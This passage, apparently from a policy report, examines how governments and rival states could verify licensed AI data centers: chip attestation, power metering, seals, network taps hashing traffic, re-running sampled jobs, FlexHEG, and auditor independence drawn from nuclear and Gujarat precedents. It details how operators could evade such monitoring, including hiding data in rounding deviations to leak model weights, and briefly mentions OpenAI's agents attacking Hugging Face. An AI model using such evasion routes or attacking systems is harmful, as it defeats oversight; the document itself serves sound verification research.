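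A replica server with copied keys could still sign correctly. Inspectors can check for this by timing the server on a short, demanding computation with a known answer. A cheap computer hidden in the case would take much longer than eight AI chips. The test is crude, but a smuggler could pass it only by installing a similar amount of computing power, which would defeat the purpose of the fraud.

Counting the chips in each server matters because an operator may remove only some of them. The IAEA distinguishes a "gross defect", where an item is missing or has been replaced by a dummy, from a "partial defect", where some of the material has been removed, and it chooses its measurements accordingly. An operator that wanted 800 AI chips could take all eight from 100 servers or one from each of 800 servers. If inspectors check only whether a server starts, they will miss the removal of single chips.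 If they get a signed reply from every chip in the servers they sample, single missing chips become much easier to find than emptied servers, because a sample of 300 servers would almost certainly include at least one of the 800 incomplete ones.

Inspectors need a place to unpack and start a boxed server. This is impractical in a warehouse for the largest systems, such as the Nvidia rack that turned up in Shanghai, which weighs more than 1,500 kg and needs liquid cooling. The inspectors could seal such a rack in its box and test it once the operator has installed it.

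### Power and cooling

Suppose each server draws 10 kilowatts at full load, which is typical for a machine with eight AI chips. The 10,000 servers would then draw about 100 megawatts, and the cooling system would have to remove about as much heat. Inspectors can compare the two figures with each other and with bills from the electricity company, which has no obvious reason to help the operator.

These totals reveal only large discrepancies. If 3,000 of the servers were replicas, the load would be about 30 megawatts short. But 100 missing servers would account for only 1 megawatt, which normal changes in workload could easily hide. The totals can also reveal undeclared servers. If 2,000 of them in the next hall shared the connection, they would add about 20 megawatts.

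An operator can explain a low reading by claiming that many servers are idle, and it can raise the reading with electric heaters, which also warm the cooling water. Inspectors should therefore watch the meters while the operator makes changes they request. For example, they could pick a row of 100 servers and ask the operator to run them at full load, then switch them off. The row's load should fall by about 1 megawatt. Heaters could imitate this too, but the operator would have to put them in the right row before knowing which row the inspectors would choose.

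Baker and colleagues go further and propose permanent sensors whose readings should match the work the operator declares. The unsolved problems they list include designing the sensors and building models that predict how much power a given AI task should use. The inspectors' own meters also have to come from someone both sides trust.

### Seals and cameras

A test shows only the hardware's condition on the day of the visit. IAEA inspectors seal containers whose contents they have checked, so that they don't have to measure the contents again if the seal is intact. Each of the agency's traditional metal seals has unique scratches inside its cap, which the agency photographs before use. At a later visit, an inspector removes the seal and takes it back to headquarters in Vienna, where specialists compare the scratches with the photographs.

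In a data center, seals suit spare servers in storage. After testing a spare, the inspectors can seal its box and check only the seal next time. Seals are less practical on running racks, which technicians have to open whenever a part fails. With 80,000 AI chips in the building, that could happen every day, so a broken seal would be weak evidence of tampering. The operator could log each opening, but the government would then depend on the operator's log again.

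Cameras on the loading docks would interfere less with the work and reveal less about customers than cameras in the halls. Servers are large and heavy, so recording the exits would make it hard to remove 100 of them unnoticed. Cameras could miss a single AI chip, which fits in a backpack, but chip-level attestation could detect its removal because the chip would no longer respond within 10 ms unless the operator kept it nearby.

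### How many visits a government can make

BIS calls its site visits end-use checks. Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement* reports 1,840 checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025. The bureau made 54 of them before granting a license and 1,786 after shipment. Officers stationed at US embassies and consulates carried out about 88%.

That is about 25 checks per country per year for every kind of controlled product, not only AI chips. In calendar year 2025, BIS processed about 30,500 license applications, and some of its checks concern shipments that needed no license. Its enforcement chief, David Peters, told Congress in February 2026 that resources were "spread thin", according to The Hans India's *US vows tougher export control enforcement*. The president's 2027 budget request would raise enforcement funding from $122 million to $301 million and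 add 370 positions, according to Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era*. Even with several times its present staff, BIS could rarely spare eight people for three days at one site.

Companies also get advance warning of these checks. Mondaq describes how the embassy, the consulate or the host government first contacts the foreign company in a letter that identifies the transactions. This is courteous, and the host country often allows no alternative. But a dishonest company can learn from the letter which boxes to prepare, and the relabeling in the Super Micro case allegedly took place before a check of this kind.

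A government with so few officers will have to leave most inspections to a verifier, but it can use its own people to repeat a small part of the verifier's work. For example, two officials could arrive a day after the verifier's team has left and retest a random 20 of the 300 servers the team tested. If the results differ, the government has evidence about the reliability of the verifier's work as well as the operator's compliance.

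### Who checks the inspectors

An inspector might overlook a replica by mistake or deliberately. The first safeguard is that much of the work described above produces evidence that the inspector can't fake. If the government supplies the nonces, each signed reply proves that a particular chip answered during the visit, and an inspector who skipped the visit would have no replies to submit. But a corrupt inspector could leave the network cable connected and let a distant chip answer, so the government also needs to know how the inspector did the test.

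Inspectors should work in pairs from different employers. An engineer from the verifier might work with a government official, or with an engineer from a rival cloud company that has an incentive to find faults. Each should write down the results before they compare notes. They should also film the test and, before leaving the site, send the government hashes of their notes and recordings, so that any later change can be detected. The operator would have to corrupt both inspectors without knowing in advance who was coming.

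Rotating inspectors makes it harder for an operator to cultivate a friendly one, but an inspector who has visited a building five times is more likely to notice a new wall. Replacing one member of the pair at a time would keep some of that knowledge. States may object to individual IAEA inspectors, and an operator should likewise be able to object to a former employee of a competitor. It should have only a few such objections and should never choose the replacement. These measures don't remove the influence of a fee that the operator pays.

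The Proof of Cloud alliance, a group of companies that build products on TEEs, is trying a form of shared inspection. It keeps a public, append-only registry that links each processor's identity to the data center where it is installed, and several members must sign each entry. zkVerify (2025), a member that checks cryptographic proofs, describes the alliance's first "ceremony", held at Devconnect, a blockchain developer conference. Participants sent random challenges to five machines at the hosting companies OVH and Leaseweb, checked the signed reports from the machines' Intel processors, and hashed their results to compare them.

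Several signatures are better than one, and anyone can read the registry, but zkVerify doesn't mention anyone looking at a machine in person. The participants seem to have tested the machines remotely, which a government could do on its own. Another member, iExec, describes physical inspection ceremonies and claims that users will be able to confirm that nobody has physically tampered with a machine. Neither a signed report nor a tour of the building can establish that. A visit can show at most that a machine was in a well-guarded place and had no visible damage that day, and the entry in the permanent registry stays the same if the machine is later moved.

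Another weakness is that the alliance's members all sell services that depend on public confidence in TEEs, so none of them gains when a machine fails inspection. They also want to protect users from an outsider who might tamper with a server, and a professional data center helps with that. In the licensing example, however, the data center itself may be the accomplice. A government that copied the alliance's shared registry should therefore choose signatories with opposed interests and have at least two of them visit the rack.

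### Past work and undeclared sites

Even a perfect inspection gives little information about what the servers did before it. The chips may keep no record of past work, and any logs in the building belong to the operator. If the inspectors find the approved model on all 300 sampled servers on Tuesday, the operator may still have run another model on Monday. Interviews can help a little. Baker and colleagues suggest questioning staff and looking for inconsistencies, a simple method with precedents. They consider its effectiveness unclear because it depends on how well accomplices lie.

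The inspectors also won't see who is using the machines over the network. As Business Today explains, a Chinese company can rent computing power from a data center abroad without importing any chips. All 10,000 servers could be in their racks, genuine and working, while a customer in another country used them for something the license forbids.

Undeclared sites are harder still to check, because inspectors normally visit only declared ones. Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors regularly checked declared nuclear material at Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research center, while Iraq pursued a secret weapons program in other buildings on the same site. The discovery led to the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors request access to other buildings on a site at two hours' notice. A similar right would help inspectors check an undeclared hall next to a declared one. For a site in another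 town, Baker and colleagues suggest relying on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies, with satellite images as a supplement.

Hardware can sometimes be found through ordinary business records, without an inspection. Bloomberg journalists found an Nvidia rack in Shanghai by reading loan documents. According to IBTimes UK's *NVIDIA-Powered Servers Surface at Alice Huang-Linked China Site*, a company called Shanghai Shuoyao had pledged the rack as collateral for a loan of 96 million yuan (about $14 million), and the filing gave its serial number. Engadget's *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center* reports that Bloomberg entered the number in a public warranty database and learned that Gigabyte had made the rack. Gigabyte declined to tell Bloomberg who had bought it. Shuoyao provides services to Megaspeed, but Bloomberg found no evidence that Megaspeed had sent the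 hardware to Shanghai.

A government could search for the serial numbers of the servers it has licensed in loan filings, insurance policies, warranty claims and repair requests. Borrowers have a reason to describe their collateral accurately, since the bank may want to inspect it. If a number appears in both the Malaysian inventory and a Chinese filing, at least one record must be wrong, which would justify an immediate visit. The search could also expose replicas, because a smuggler who moves a sticker to a dummy may leave the same number in the real server's paperwork.

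However, it finds only what people write down. The Shanghai filings cover only equipment that companies had pledged for loans, at a site that local media say could eventually hold 800,000 servers. A second company, Shanghai Kezhan, disclosed 32 servers with Nvidia's H200 chips there but gave no serial numbers to look up. In May 2025 the company had received an $11 million shipment from Malaysia labeled "storage chassis", but the customs code was for computing servers, and the price of $264,108 each was within the range for servers with Nvidia's Hopper chips. These clues are reason enough to question the shipper, but they can't connect the 32 servers to any particular license.

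## Equipment that both sides of an agreement can accept

Suppose the 10,000 servers belong to a rival state, which runs them on its own territory and has promised in a treaty to use only models on an agreed list. The inspecting state, which is now both verifier and relying party, won't trust a device that the operator could have rigged. Because the servers hold model weights and customers' data, the operator won't allow a device on site if the inspecting state could have built it for spying. A neutral verifier doesn't solve this problem, since either side may suspect that the other has bribed the verifier or broken into its equipment.

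### Two demands on one device

Nuclear inspectors have the same problem. They can check whether a container holds a warhead by measuring its radiation, but a detailed measurement would reveal secrets about the warhead's design. The inspectors need to establish that the measuring device gives correct results, which arms control experts call authentication. (In computing, the word usually means checking a user's identity.) The host state needs to establish that the device is safe and neither stores nor transmits secrets, which is called certification.

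Each demand is fairly easy to meet on its own. They conflict because whoever handles the device last before the measurement could alter it after the other side's check, so each side wants to be the last to handle it.

The usual remedy for the host's worry is an information barrier, a combination of equipment and procedures that compares the secret measurement with an agreed criterion and shows only a pass or a fail. The barrier can also protect a host that cheats, because if the host has built in a hidden switch that forces a pass, the inspectors can't see the measurement that would expose it. They can look for such a switch by presenting test items, some of which should fail, but this works only if the host doesn't know which ones.

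### What Britain and Norway learned

In 2007 Britain, which has nuclear weapons, and Norway, which has none, began designing an information barrier together. Their paper *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) describes two prototypes, one built in each country. Each had a radiation detector and a battery-powered box of ordinary electronic parts. A green light meant that the container held the declared radioactive material, and a red light that it held too little or none. The box then deleted its data. Because a colored light gives an inspector so little information, the two countries considered joint design essential.

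They tried the prototypes in an exercise in Norway in June 2009. Inspectors from "Luvania" followed the dismantling of a bomb from "Torland". The countries swapped roles, so the Norwegians played the nuclear power, and radioactive cobalt stood in for plutonium. The inspectors used the barrier four times and got a green light each time. Both teams finished with high confidence that they had met their obligations.

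However, they acknowledged obvious weaknesses. Some seals peeled off the painted walls, and the vehicles were almost impossible to seal. At times the inspectors outnumbered their escorts and could take measurements unsupervised. The host also supplied all the equipment the inspectors used inside the secure area, and the teams only pretended to authenticate it. Four green lights in a friendly exercise are therefore weak evidence that the barrier would withstand a host determined to cheat.

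A second exercise, at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment in December 2010, went worse. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (Norway and United Kingdom, 2015) reports that the British hosts had instructions to put security first and to react to requests instead of offering help. The Norwegian inspectors received no building plans and no description of how the container was made. They couldn't work out how material might leave the building or how the host might fool the detector, so they left without a suitable inspection strategy.

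The barrier improved. In 2012 the team tested it on real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland, where it had to show whether the ratio of two forms of plutonium exceeded a threshold. The team also wrote the software in both a high-level language and assembly code, which is much closer to machine instructions, to find out which version was easier to authenticate. Norway and the United Kingdom still called the device a research tool in 2015. At a 2011 workshop, delegates from 13 other states had widely accepted that equipment both sides could trust needed major technological development. In *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, Kütt and Glaser (2019) likewise found that almost thirty years of research had produced no viable and widely accepted system.

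The exercises also exposed what the two countries call the initialization problem. A green light showed that an object contained the declared material, but nothing showed that the object was a bomb of the declared type. This problem is smaller for AI inspectors, because states can hash a model's weights when they approve it and use the hash to recognize the same file later. The hash doesn't show whether the model is as harmless as its developer claimed, so that remains uncertain at approval.

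Researchers at King's College London, who studied later exercises with students, distinguish confidence, a judgment based on evidence, from trust, a positive expectation about someone's intentions. Norway and the United Kingdom warn that familiarity can make one side mistake its trust for confidence. In 2009 the two teams grew friendlier as they worked, and the inspectors described their hosts' cooperation as exemplary. Some of the inspectors' high confidence may have been trust, which rival states can't count on.

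### Identical copies and a random choice

Arms control researchers have a method that avoids the argument over who handles a device last. The two states design the device together, and the host builds, say, ten copies, if possible with critical parts from a single production batch. The host checks that none of the copies leaks secrets. The inspectors then choose one copy at random for the inspection and three to take home and dismantle. Both sides jointly seal the other six as spares. Before the inspection, they test the chosen copy together on known samples.

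The host has checked every copy, so it can accept whichever one the inspectors choose. The inspectors don't have to open the copy they use, because the host couldn't know in advance which one they would choose. If the host rigged all ten, the inspectors would find the alteration when they dismantled copies at home. If it rigged only some, its best option would be to rig two. That would give it about a 13% chance that the inspectors use a rigged copy and dismantle only sound ones, and a 53% chance that they dismantle a rigged one. These odds assume that the laboratory recognizes every alteration.

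The inspectors can't take home the copy that made the measurement, because it may still contain secrets. The British-Norwegian design reduces this problem by using separate modules. The inspectors can have the host replace any module before the measurement and then examine the removed module. After the measurement, they could examine every module except the one that processed the data.

Simple parts make the laboratory's work easier. Kütt and Glaser chose the 6502, a processor used in 1970s home computers. Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019) quotes Kütt as saying scientists can check every transistor in it. The 6502 has a few thousand transistors, while the H100 has 80 billion. It can process a radiation measurement, but it can't re-run a modern AI model. Equipment for AI therefore has to combine simple parts that both sides can inspect with complicated parts that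 only one side needs to trust.

### Recording the traffic

Two proposals from 2026 divide the equipment in this way. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes the whole system. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, which Cankaya co-wrote, specifies the part that records traffic.

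The recording starts with a network tap, a device that copies whatever passes through a cable. The two states put a guarded boundary around a group of servers and run every cable that crosses it through a tap. The tap hashes the traffic in groups of packets, the small units in which networks send data. The inspecting state receives only the hashes, and the operator keeps the traffic. This commits the operator to a record without revealing it, because the hashes would no longer match if the operator later changed the record.

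The operator doesn't have to trust the tap that the inspecting state relies on. An optical splitter, which in its simplest form is two glass fibers fused together, gives the operator a copy of everything the tap sends out. The operator recalculates the hashes from its own copy of the traffic and confirms that the tap sent nothing else. It also re-sends the hashes through its own equipment on its own schedule, so a rigged tap can't be used to hide a message in the timing or shape of the light. The inspecting state uses another splitter to confirm that the operator forwarded the hashes unchanged. A splitter contains no circuits, so both sides can examine it under a microscope or remove one for laboratory testing at short notice.

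A hash can still reveal secret data if it covers too little traffic. Chatbots often send their answers one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If the vocabulary has about 200,000 tokens, the inspecting state could hash every possible message in advance, then look up each recorded hash to recover the text. The fingerprinting paper suggests putting at least ten tokens in each message or hashing many packets together.

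The operator might smuggle out the results of forbidden work in details that the record doesn't explain. For example, a computer that opens a network connection can choose a port number, and choosing 5000 instead of 5001 sends one secret bit. The proposed gateway replaces such numbers with random ones that both sides generate together, and releases packets on a fixed schedule.

The model's answers can leak much more data. Because of rounding differences, a re-run may not reproduce an answer exactly, so the checker has to tolerate small deviations, and the operator can hide data in them. The paper estimates the leak at about 0.1 bits per token. If the 80,000 AI chips in the example each produced 2,000 tokens per second, the rate the paper assumes, they could leak 16 megabits per second. At that rate, a one-terabyte model would leak in less than six days. This worst case assumes that every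 chip is fully busy and the operator controls all the answers, but it would defeat the purpose of the taps unless re-runs become exact.

Storage is a smaller obstacle. Under the paper's deliberately wasteful assumptions, a year of traffic from the 80,000 chips would fill about 36,000 large hard drives. The drives would cost roughly €18 million, less than 1% of the price of the chips.

The paper offers a design and estimates but no working device. Its Python simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while the servers in the example could send about 256,000. The researchers expect existing hardware to close that gap. They cite a device built by another team that cleans up traffic at 100,000 megabits per second, which makes the speed plausible. It is less clear whether the combined system would stop a skilled attacker, and the researchers call for specialists to attack it.

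### Re-running a random sample

The operator labels its record, for example by declaring that a block of hashes came from an approved model answering a customer. The inspecting state can challenge any block weeks or months later. It sends the challenge over a one-way link into a small isolated facility inside the operator's data center. The operator must then supply the traffic behind the hashes and the settings of the original job.

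Cankaya wants at least three separately built computers in this facility, one trusted by the operator, one by the inspecting state and one by a third party. They should share as few parts and as little software as possible, so that a single flaw can't corrupt them all. Each computer checks the traffic against the hashes, re-runs the job and judges whether it followed the rules. No result leaves the facility until the computers agree. If the checks find no problem, the inspecting state might get back only the hashes it challenged. Otherwise, it might get the hashes of the suspicious data.

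Re-running a large model quickly takes AI chips that nobody can fully inspect. In Cankaya's design, a small trusted computer sends the job to fast untrusted chips without revealing the answer that the operator claims. A rigged chip therefore can't copy the answer and has to compute it, unless someone has hidden the answer in the job itself.

The method also requires computers that correctly run the same computation to get identical results. The operator must therefore log the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how it divided the model among chips and how many requests it processed together. Cankaya argues that different hardware can then reproduce the arithmetic exactly, and has demonstrated this for a model with 4 billion parameters. The demonstration software is not yet efficient, and the largest models are hundreds of times bigger than the one tested.

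Random sampling limits how many records the inspecting state has to re-run, just as it limits how much inspectors have to check at a site. If one record in 1,000 is false, 3,000 checks have a 95% chance of finding a problem, whether the operator handles a million requests a day or a billion. But if only ten requests in a billion broke the rules, 3,000 checks would have about a 0.003% chance of finding one. Sampling is therefore much better suited to enforcing a ban on running an unapproved model at scale than a ban on a single dangerous request.

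Cryptographic proofs might eventually replace the isolated facility, because the operator could prove what it ran without exposing its data to anyone else's computer. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip to prove a single pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. At that rate, 100 chips could prove almost 11,000 sampled requests a day. If all the proofs succeeded, the inspecting state could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the day's requests broke the rules. Proofs for larger models would take more computation, and researchers have not yet built proofs that reproduce AI chips' rounding.

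### Whether both sides have to trust the same chip

An earlier MIRI report on verification mechanisms discusses a mutually trusted data center, where both sides trust the hardware to handle secrets and report accurately. The report says it would probably be a major undertaking. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), a proposal Petrie and Aarne set out in a three-part series in 2025, would put the trusted hardware next to each AI chip. An openly designed processor in a tamper-resistant enclosure would monitor the chip's work and allow only what the agreed rules permit. Cankaya considers mutually trusted chips unnecessary and wants researchers to give them very low priority.

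Cankaya's case is based partly on nuclear researchers' long failure to produce trusted electronics of any complexity. Attackers have also become better at hiding changes. Researchers have altered the chemical treatment of a chip's transistors without adding any circuits, a change that is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Cankaya also wants a system that states could add to existing servers within weeks or months, ideally for less than 1% of the servers' cost, whereas new AI hardware takes years to arrive.

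With FlexHEG, a processor next to the chip could stop a forbidden job before it runs. Taps and re-runs reveal a violation only afterwards, which may be too late if the job trained a dangerous model. An open design would let both sides look for flaws, though it wouldn't prove that the factory had followed it.

The disagreement is narrower than it appears, because Cankaya's isolated facility is itself a small mutually trusted data center, perhaps only three racks, assembled from computers that each side trusts separately. It counts as one because it has to protect the operator's secrets from a computer that the inspecting state controls, and both sides have to accept its verdict. Guarding three racks is far easier than guarding thousands, but Cankaya still lists basic questions as open, including how to install the computers securely, how to power them and which device should feed them their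 data.

In the proposal, Cankaya treats any processor that a state hasn't made and assembled at home as untrusted. The United States and China might be able to make and assemble their own processors for small devices, but most countries couldn't and would have to rely on an ally's equipment.

### Guards, false alarms and undeclared computers

Taps don't work if the operator can send data around them. Cankaya therefore proposes using guards, cameras and sensors to monitor the perimeter, the taps' cabling, everyone who enters and any suspicious radio or sound signals. Eliminating hidden channels is unrealistic, so the aim is to keep them below kilobits per second. At one kilobit per second, a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years to leak. A day's leakage at that rate could still contain several thousand pages of text, so an operator could get useful answers from a forbidden model. In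 the isolated facility, even a few leaked bits could matter because the inspecting state's computer there handles the operator's secrets.

FlexHEG would need fewer guards if its enclosures worked, but the enclosures would have to resist tampering for years in a building that the opponent controls, and the opponent could practice on spare copies. Cankaya doubts that anyone will soon be able to guarantee such resistance against a highly capable state. A single shared data center would be easier to guard than many small facilities, but operators would have to send their secrets to it.

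False alarms are harder to plan for. A failed re-run may be evidence of cheating, but a faulty memory chip or a software bug can also make a re-run fail. If innocent faults cause one re-run in 1,000 to fail, 3,000 checks will produce about three false alarms. An operator who cheated on one job in 1,000 would cause about the same number of true alarms.

Because no result leaves the isolated facility unless the computers agree, a guilty operator could block a damning verdict by making its own computer disagree. The inspecting state would learn that something had gone wrong but not what. The inspecting state could also abuse the rule, since a deliberate fault can carry one bit of secret information out of the facility. Cankaya wants the two sides to agree in advance on how many faults to tolerate and on an investigation to determine whether the cause was error or malice, but doesn't specify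 how that investigation would work.

The whole design relies on deterrence, so this omission weakens it. Cankaya's *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* aims to make cheating a losing bet, which depends on the penalty as well as the chance of detection. A state that can pass off a violation as a malfunction may face no penalty. An alarm can also damage relations between honest parties. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, an exercise that two allies, the US and Britain, sponsored in 2010 and 2011 showed how easily participants' confidence could be disrupted. With FlexHEG, a false alarm could stop legitimate work immediately, so operators would press for looser rules.

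An operator could also do forbidden work on declared servers and keep the results inside the boundary, where the taps wouldn't record them. Inspectors could look for unexplained use of the chips. They could also have the servers fill their memory with random data, which would overwrite anything hidden there, and then return randomly chosen pieces of it. Cankaya estimates that this would take tens of minutes for the working memory of a group of servers and hours for their disks. A server could cheat by borrowing a neighbor's memory. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that inspectors can detect this over a network by timing the replies, so inspectors might have to disconnect the servers from one another first.

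None of these designs covers undeclared computers. Taps record only the traffic on the cables they are attached to, a FlexHEG processor controls only its own chip, and a trusted data center examines only the work that operators submit. The fingerprinting paper explicitly excludes this problem. The treaty would therefore need a way to track AI chips from the factory to the data center, using records that both states accept.

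## Appointing, paying, testing and disciplining the verifier

Taps and re-runs can establish which model an operator's servers ran, but not whether the operator guards that model well enough against theft. Suppose the license for the 10,000 servers also requires the operator to keep "adequate" safeguards against theft of the approved model. The verifier reads the operator's security plans, interviews its engineers, watches a drill and concludes that the safeguards are adequate. The government can't recompute that conclusion the way it can recompute a hash, and two honest experts might disagree about it.

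Much of what outsiders want to know about AI companies involves this kind of judgment. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine a company's whole organization, including how it uses its models internally and makes safety decisions. A government that can't check such a judgment directly can still control who chooses the verifier, who pays it, who reviews its work and what it loses if the work is bad.

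### How a client can influence a verifier

Suppose an operator can choose among three verifiers, each of which charges $2 million a year. It can ask each one how it would interpret "adequate" and hire the most lenient, without bribing anyone. A verifier that finds the operator noncompliant may lose $20 million in fees over ten years, while a reputation for leniency attracts new clients. Brundage and colleagues want standardized terms of engagement to prevent companies from shopping for a favorable auditor.

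Research on credit ratings suggests that this pressure affects findings. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison by Strobl and Xia of two rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rates and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings of the same company differed more when the one paid by companies plausibly had more business at stake. The paper also cites psychologists who argue that auditors deeply involved in a client's interests can't stay impartial. If that is right, even a verifier that tries to be fair may drift toward the operator's view.

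A verifier can also depend on a company without receiving a fee. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*, the investigation used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided for free. METR worked with a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. Free access doesn't prove bias, but an evaluator that will need it again has a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

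### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to counter this pressure comes from factories in western India. Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year. The plant chooses and pays the audit firm, which sends its report to the plant and the state's pollution regulator.

The system had formal safeguards. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years and could audit at most 15 plants a year. No firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate. Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. The researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, would cost about 40,000 rupees. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for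 an audit, which suggests that some auditors were not taking all the measurements.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment that covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly selected about half the plants for new rules and left the rest under the old ones. Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, which the plant had to accept. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the average cost and leave a modest profit. Staff from engineering colleges, which never audited these plants, made unannounced visits, typically about ten days after the auditor's, to repeat a random 20% of the readings.

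In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched those of the colleges. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept average pay the same.

Late in that year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. The results for airborne particles were striking. Auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit, but the colleges found 59% above it. Many of the auditors' figures were just below the limit, where they would show compliance without looking suspiciously good:

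| Share of particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors | Colleges |
|---|---|---|
| Plants under the old rules | 73% | 19% |
| Plants under the new rules | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules reported readings within the legal limit 29 percentage points more often than the colleges did. The new rules cut that gap by about 80%, to roughly 5 points. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported higher pollution at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come only from more honest firms joining the program.

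When the researchers surveyed both groups about six months after the last audits, they found that the new rules had also reduced average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The dirtiest plants made the largest reductions. The regulator reserves its harshest penalties for such plants, and in the year before the experiment it had cut off water or electricity to about one plant in ten. More truthful reports would probably have reduced pollution less if the regulator had rarely acted on them.

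Because the researchers introduced the new rules as a package, they can't say how much each part contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. An auditor could accept a higher fee and still take a side payment from the plant. Repeat measurements would deter little if plants could still reward lenient auditors by hiring them again, and random assignment would fail if the fee didn't cover the measurements. The researchers have some non-experimental evidence that accuracy pay helped on its own. The higher fee alone probably doesn't explain the results, because proper measurements cost auditors about 26,000 rupees more on average, while their pay rose by only about 21,000.

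The central fund used money raised for the study, so the experiment doesn't show how to pay for such a system permanently. About 30% of the plants in each group filed no audit report in a typical year, and the new rules did not change that.

### What carries over to AI

In the example, the government could choose the verifier by lot, require the operator to pay a set fee into a fund, and keep the sole right to end the contract. The operator could then no longer reward a lenient verifier or dismiss a strict one. But the verifier would depend on the government, which might want to find a violation in order to help a domestic competitor, so the operator would need a right to appeal to someone independent of both the government and the verifier.

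Random assignment works less well in a small market. The Gujarat experiment had 42 audit firms in its first year, but few organizations are qualified to audit the handful of leading AI developers. If only three verifiers are qualified, the operator can build relationships with all three, and each can expect to be assigned to that operator again within a few years. The government could instead draw individuals from different firms, universities and public institutes. A pool of 40 people allows 91,390 different teams of four, so the operator could hardly prepare for a particular team.

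Many people in such a pool would have worked for AI companies or might want to. Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods for people moving from a company to an audit role or back. They also call for rapid growth in the number of auditors. These aims conflict at first, because a strict cooling-off period excludes some of the people who know the systems best.

Repeating an audit is also harder at an AI company. An engineering college can put its own probe in the same chimney, but a second audit team needs access to the same secrets, and the company may resist granting it. The company may also have changed its system in the ten days between visits, so the license should require the operator to preserve the model, its settings and the relevant documents as they were on the day of the audit.

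Paying a verifier for accuracy requires a correct answer to compare its findings with. The government can get one for a count of servers, but when the question is whether a safeguard is adequate, it could only reward the verifier for agreeing with a second team. If each team expected the other to pass the operator, both could earn the bonus by passing it. The government should therefore pay for accuracy only on findings it can check.

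### Repeating the verifier's work

A second team can repeat some of the verifier's judgments, just as officials can retest some of the servers that the verifier's team tested. The government should give the second team the same documents and access that the verifier had, but not the verifier's conclusions. It should choose which judgments to repeat only after the verifier has filed its report.

Two teams can disagree even when both do good work, but disagreements that mostly go in one direction suggest that one team is stricter. Suppose both teams rate 30 safeguards and disagree about 10. If they are equally strict, each should be the more lenient in about half of those cases, and the chance that the verifier would be more lenient in all 10 is 1 in 1,024. Such a result could also mean that the second team is unusually strict, so a third team should review some of the disputed ratings before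 the government accuses anyone.

### Inspecting the verifier's files

A supervisor can also check whether the evidence in the verifier's working papers supports its conclusion, without having to decide again whether the safeguards were adequate. A verifier that called the safeguards adequate without testing any would fail the inspection even if its conclusion was right.

In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after a series of accounting scandals, inspects the auditors of listed companies. Its best-known measure is the deficiency rate, the share of inspected audits in which the firm signed its opinion without sufficient evidence. As PCAOB (2026) explains in its report on Deloitte, a deficiency doesn't necessarily mean that the company's accounts were wrong.

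The four largest firms' combined deficiency rate rose from 12% in 2020 to 26% in 2022 and 2023, then fell to 20% in 2024, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year*. It was 8% in the 2025 results, published in August 2026. Inspectors found deficiencies in 3 of 64 Ernst & Young audits, down from 18 of 64 a year earlier, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*.

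The Big Four audit firms may have improved, or their supervisor, the PCAOB, may have become less strict. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) puts the odds that random variation explains the four firms' combined improvement at 1 in 14,000. A change in which audits the inspectors examined could also explain it. According to Thomson Reuters' *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*, inspectors choose most audits by risk and only some at random.

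The blog is suspicious because the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members, cut its budget and required it to reduce its staff. Audit firms see a draft of their inspection report and can challenge findings confidentially before publication. The board dated all four reports on the same day in 2025, but the dates for 2026 are spread over nine weeks, which might mean that some firms won changes. The PCAOB also published a staff study of the previous year's smaller improvement, but not of this one. The blog acknowledges that its explanation is speculative.

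The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), which gives the audit profession's view, interprets the results as meaningful progress. The PCAOB found deficiencies in about a third of the audits it inspected at the next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton. It also found faults in 66% of the brokerage firm audits it examined, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). These findings are consistent with both real progress at the four largest firms and the blog's suspicion that the PCAOB was gentler only with the most influential firms.

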